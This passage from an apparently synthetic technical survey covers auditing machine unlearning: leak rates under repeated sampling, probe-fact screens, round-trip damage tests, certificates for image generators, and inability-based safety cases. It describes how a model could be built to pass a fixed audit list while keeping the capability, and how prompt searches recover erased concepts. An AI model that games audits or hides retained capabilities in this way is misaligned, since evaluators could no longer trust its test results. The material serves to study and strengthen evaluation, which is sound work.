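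A low leak rate per answer can still be too high if users can ask the same question repeatedly. If 300 sampled answers to a question contain no leak, the upper bound on its leak rate is 0.99% per answer. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak in 128 answers is 72%. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. The table gives the average percentage of questions for which at least one of $k$ answers implied the correct answer, according to an automatic judge.

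| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The retrained model had never seen these authors, so its 62.2% must come from guesses and errors by the judge. An auditor who required a score near zero would reject it. At 128 answers, NPO scores 12.3 points higher than the retrained model, and this difference is better evidence of remaining knowledge than NPO's raw score. RULE-GradDiff, which Reisizadeh and colleagues developed to prevent such leaks, scores far below the retrained model. It therefore doesn't behave like a model that was never taught the subject, though a developer who wants silence on that subject may welcome the low score.

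### Screening with facts that no model has seen

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung tested several audit rules on models whose training they controlled. They used nine open models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and five random seeds per model, for 45 cases. In each case, they produced a taught model by training the base model on four invented facts to forget, four to retain, and ordinary text. They trained a retrained reference the same way, but without the four facts to forget. They included facts to retain because a developer could otherwise unlearn perfectly by going back to the base model. They then applied up to five unlearning methods per case, at several settings, producing 820 candidate models in total.

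A common rule compares a candidate model's output probabilities with a reference model's on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that this rule gives better scores to candidates that retain more of the knowledge. On paraphrases not used in any training, the candidates it rated adequate had an average loss 2.82 nats below that of a model that never learned the facts, which corresponds to giving the right answers about 17 times the probability. Gradient ascent, NPO and a third method had mostly suppressed only the phrasings they trained on. Two methods that partly undo the weight changes worked better across phrasings but damaged knowledge of the facts the model was meant to keep.

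They therefore built a screen that uses paraphrases and needs no reference. It compares the forgotten facts with probe facts, which are invented facts of the same type that no model has seen. For each fact $f$, the screen calculates how far the candidate's loss $L_C$ lies above the base model's loss $L_0$:

$$\Delta_f = L_C(f) - L_0(f)$$

The base model had learned neither the forgotten facts nor the probe facts. The differences for the forgotten facts should be similar to those for the probe facts if the candidate has lost the forgotten facts, and lower if it retains them. A rank test on the combined list checks whether the forgotten facts rank lower than chance would explain.

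This test needs enough probe facts to be able to reject anything. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ probes, there are $\binom{m+n}{m}$ equally likely ways for the forgotten facts to fall in the ranking by chance, so the smallest possible p-value is one divided by that number. When the auditor tests $K$ candidates together at an overall error rate $\alpha$, the standard correction for multiple tests requires a p-value of at most $\alpha/K$ for the clearest case. No candidate can fail unless

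$$\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

With 20 candidates and $\alpha = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 400. Four forgotten facts and four probes give only 70 arrangements, so even a candidate that had forgotten nothing would pass. Using eight probes gives 495 arrangements, which is enough. The screen rejected none of the 820 candidates with four probes, but rejected 498 with 16 probes (4,845 arrangements). Adding probes only requires asking more questions, whereas adding forgotten facts would change the training under study.

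In a final check with new phrasings, the screen rejected the taught model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. But passing the screen is weak evidence that the capability was removed. Of the 322 candidates that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent to the never-learned level within a margin of 0.93 nats, the typical difference between two retrained references.

### Thresholds that the reference fails

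The screen detects remaining knowledge but not damage to the rest of the model, so Yang and Yeung added a round-trip test. They retrain the candidate on the forgotten facts, then measure how much its output probabilities differ from the taught model's on retained facts and ordinary text. Retraining should restore the taught model if unlearning removed only the forgotten facts, but any other damage should remain.

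At first, a candidate had to pass the screen, keep its loss on retained facts to 0.5 nats or less, and finish the round trip within 0.5 nats of the taught model. Only three of the 820 candidates met all three requirements. Yang and Yeung then tested the reference the same way. Of the 45 cases, it passed the screen in 43, met the limit on retained facts in 11, passed the round trip in seven, and met all three requirements in one.

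The fixed limits were too strict for these models. The taught model had unlearned nothing, but it met the limit on retained facts in only four cases because it had never memorised those facts well enough (its median loss was 1.20 nats). It also failed the round trip in 31 cases, because any further training moves a model, and the distance grew with the number of training steps.

The recalibrated test measures damage relative to what the reference and the taught model achieve. It also requires the candidate's loss on the forgotten facts to be within a set tolerance of the reference's. The tolerance for each model family is the difference Yang and Yeung found between independently retrained references, which ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats. This version certified 38 candidates in 15 of the 45 cases and abstained in the other 30.

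Even this modest result depends on the tolerance. The Qwen models had the noisiest retraining and therefore the loosest tolerance, and they accounted for 29 of the 38 certified candidates. When the strictest tolerance was applied to every family, only four candidates passed, each in a different case. Each tolerance is also based on only three retrained models. The test did not measure how quickly a candidate relearned the facts, so a certified candidate might still relearn them faster than the reference.

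An audit can properly end in abstention, which means the evidence supports neither a certificate nor a finding that the capability remains. An auditor should abstain when there are too few probes to reject anything, when no candidate meets the limits, or when nobody can work out how a model that was never taught the task would behave.

### When the right score is unknowable

Yang and Yeung prove a theorem about the last of these situations. Let $X$ be everything an auditor can measure without a reference: the candidates' losses on the forgotten facts, their round-trip results, and the taught model's losses on probe facts. Let $\tau^*$ be the reference's loss on the forgotten facts, which marks how much forgetting is enough. Under two assumptions, there is a rule for choosing an adequate candidate using only $X$ if and only if $X$ determines $\tau^*$.

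The condition is necessary because two situations can have identical measurements $X$ but different values of $\tau^*$. For example, the forgotten fact may be arbitrary in one, while in the other the retained data implies it, so the reference can still produce it. Any rule based on $X$ picks the same candidate in both. By the first assumption, no candidate is adequate in both, so the rule must be wrong in one of them.

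Conversely, if $X$ determines $\tau^*$, the auditor can discard candidates that have forgotten too little and choose the one with the best round-trip result. The second assumption is that this candidate is close to the reference. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that both assumptions are strong.

On TOFU, for example, a model retrained without the forgotten authors had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on answers about them, because much of the wording is predictable, while probe questions had a loss of about 8. The screen therefore rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs. The same problem affects French translation. A model that never saw French can guess "information" but not "chien", so an auditor who sets the expected score using words from an invented language will demand too much forgetting.

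An auditor can check for this problem by giving the base model the retained evidence for a fact and comparing its loss with the taught model's. If the losses are close, the fact can be inferred from the evidence and the screen is unsuitable. In a controlled experiment, the gap estimated this way had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the reference and the taught model.

### A fixed list of questions

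Checks that use only a model's outputs can be defeated. In 12 of the 45 cases, a model that still held the facts passed all of Yang and Yeung's output-only checks.

Yang and Yeung also argue that no fixed, finite list of questions can certify every possible model. For any such list, a model could answer the listed questions exactly as the reference does and keep the capability for everything else. Its audit outputs would be identical to the reference's, so no analysis of them could tell the two apart. Yang and Yeung therefore limit their certificate to models whose developers did not design them to pass it.

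The argument does not cover auditors who choose questions at random, inspect the weights or know how the developer trained the model. If the auditor draws the questions after receiving the model, the bound of $3/n$ holds even for a dishonest developer, but it covers only the pool the questions come from.

### A certificate for image generators

*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) extends this kind of bound from a list of prompts to a region around them. An image generator first turns a prompt into an embedding, a set of vectors that guides the image. Researchers usually test whether the generator has forgotten a concept, such as an artist's style, by searching for prompts that bring it back. The result depends on how long they search. For one unlearning method, the success rate of these searches rose from 0% with 100 queries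 to 65% with 10,000.

Mansi and colleagues instead take prompts about the concept and move their embeddings in a direction associated with it, within set limits. One classifier checks that each new embedding still represents the concept, and another checks whether the concept appears in the resulting image. If $\hat p_1$ is the share of embeddings that fail the first check and $\hat p_2$ the share of images that show the concept, the certificate has the form

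$$p_{\text{total}} \le \hat p_1 + \hat p_2 + \hat e_1 + \hat e_2 + \text{sampling margins}.$$

Here $\hat e_1$ and $\hat e_2$ are the classifiers' measured error rates. The formula treats every failed embedding as a possible leak. Hoeffding's inequality shows that $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$ independent samples are enough to keep one sampling margin to $\epsilon$ with error probability $\delta$. A margin of 0.005 with $\delta = 0.001$ takes about 138,000 samples.

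The paper's worked example is a generator that has unlearned nothing, tested for violent images:

$$0.268 + 0.158 + 0.134 + 0.137 + 0.040 = 0.737$$

With 99% confidence, the chance of a violent image is at most 73.7%. Only 15.8 percentage points of this bound come from images the classifier flagged as violent. If it had flagged none, the bound would still be 57.9%, so certifying successful removal in this example would require better classifiers and embeddings.

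The certificate is also less certain than the stated 99%. The inequality requires independent samples, and the 138,000 samples are variations on a few hundred prompts. If only 600 were effectively independent, a margin of 0.005 would become 0.076. The bound also covers only the average over randomly chosen embeddings, so particular embeddings can leak far more often.

Across six unlearning methods, three types of concept and two generators, the average bounds ranged from 5.1% to 71.1%. In four of the 36 combinations, a prompt-search attack succeeded more often than the bound allowed. Mansi and colleagues found that the prompts in these attacks were mostly incoherent text, which their region may not include.

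### What a text version would need

A counterpart for text tasks would need to generate requests for the task in many forms, including instructions, demonstrations and other languages, and check that each altered version is still a request for the task. Moving a prompt's embedding can produce inputs that nobody could type, although someone with the weights could still feed them to the model.

A text version of the image certificate would need a grader with a known error rate. Perl programming is a good candidate task because an auditor can run each program against a set of tests. French translation is harder to grade because a sentence has many acceptable translations, so the auditor would need human graders or another model. If grading errors add to the bound as they do for images, a grader that errs 3% of the time would prevent any bound below 3%. The text version should also have a matched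 reference, which the image certificate lacks.

It is harder to certify that retraining won't restore the capability. An auditor could choose the examples, learning rate and random seed at random for each recovery attempt. If 59 independent attempts all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that another attempt chosen the same way has less than a 5% chance of succeeding. This bound doesn't cover an attacker, who will search for the best settings instead of choosing them at random.

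### Arguing from inability

Developers can use such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and developers of safety-critical systems maintain them until they retire the system.

An inability argument is a safety case claiming that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, contrast it with a control argument, which relies on the safeguards. Removing the capability would support an inability argument, but if the model has only learned to suppress it by refusing, the developer needs a control argument and must show that the refusals will hold.

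The template divides the main claim into smaller ones that tests can support. A developer first describes how the system might cause harm, then picks measurable tasks that someone would have to perform to cause it, and finally shows that the model fails them. At each step the developer lists "defeaters", which are reasons the claim could be false despite the evidence. A zero-failure bound can support the last step, but showing that the tasks were well chosen requires separate evidence, such as expert judgement or experiments with people.

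*Safety Cases* (2024) describes a standard argument structure that already includes recovery tests. The model must fail the tasks even after developers fine-tune it to do them, and the developers must show that fine-tuning reliably brings out such capabilities. Goemans and colleagues add that this argument could fail if a well-resourced attacker has better training data than the evaluator.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that an understanding of the system, instead of its test scores, could in theory be the basis for arguing that a model lacks a capability. Internal measurements showing that a model no longer forms a task vector could support such an argument but not establish it alone, because a model can do a task without a clear vector for it.

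For models with public weights, the fine-tuning claim is the main obstacle. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites several works that regard resistance to many kinds of tampering as convincing evidence that a model lacks the machinery for a harmful behaviour. Its own safeguards, which include filtering the training data, were useful but breakable. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training is not currently enough by itself to support a safety case for an open-weight model. They tested harmless stand-ins in models of up to eight billion parameters, but a safety case for a dangerous capability would need positive evidence, and their results provide none.

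The argument also weakens as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely less on such arguments in the long run, because their systems will eventually cross the thresholds. Reliable removal could delay that crossing for a narrow capability, but not for one that follows from general skill.

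### What an audit report should state

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) shows what published inability cases tend to omit. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The six reviewers praised the argument's clear structure but found no definition of "severe harm", no description of which software around the model the case covered, and no statement of how long the case would remain valid.

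*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and much of it applies to unlearning. The table adds the items needed to support a claim that a capability was removed. The entries for French are invented.

| Item | What the report should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The task, and the abilities that must survive | Translating new words and sentences into French, while keeping Spanish |
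| Model | The exact version, and any safeguards active during testing | The released weights, without an output filter |
| Formats | The kinds of question, the number of items and how the model picks tokens | Instructions, demonstrations, multiple choice and yes-or-no questions, with 300 random items each |
| Budget | The recovery methods, data, training steps and settings | No retraining, or up to 100 examples with four learning rates |
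| Reference | The comparison model and its score on every test | A model trained without French, given the same retraining |
| Precision | The number format at each stage | Retraining in 32 bits, scoring in 32, 16 and 4 bits |
| Error rate | The confidence level for the whole audit, and how often the reference passes | 95% for all tests together |
| Validity | What would end the certificate | A new version of the model, or a successful recovery within the budget |

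The error rate should cover the whole audit because a claim of removal concerns the best score over all formats and recovery attempts. The example has 60 tests, from four formats, five retraining conditions and three scoring precisions. If each test has a 5% chance of giving a wrong bound and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is about 95%. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the auditor can allow each test about a 0.083% chance of error. The bound after 300 failures then rises from 1.0% to 2.3%. This bound applies only to the retrained models the auditor tested, since retraining on different examples could recover more.

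*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that common ways of reporting benchmarks can rely on unstated assumptions, mix different notions of performance and estimate uncertainty poorly. For unlearning, the most useful safeguard against these faults is to set the pass thresholds before testing and publish the audited model's results alongside those of a reference model that never had the capability, so that readers can see whether the reference would have passed.
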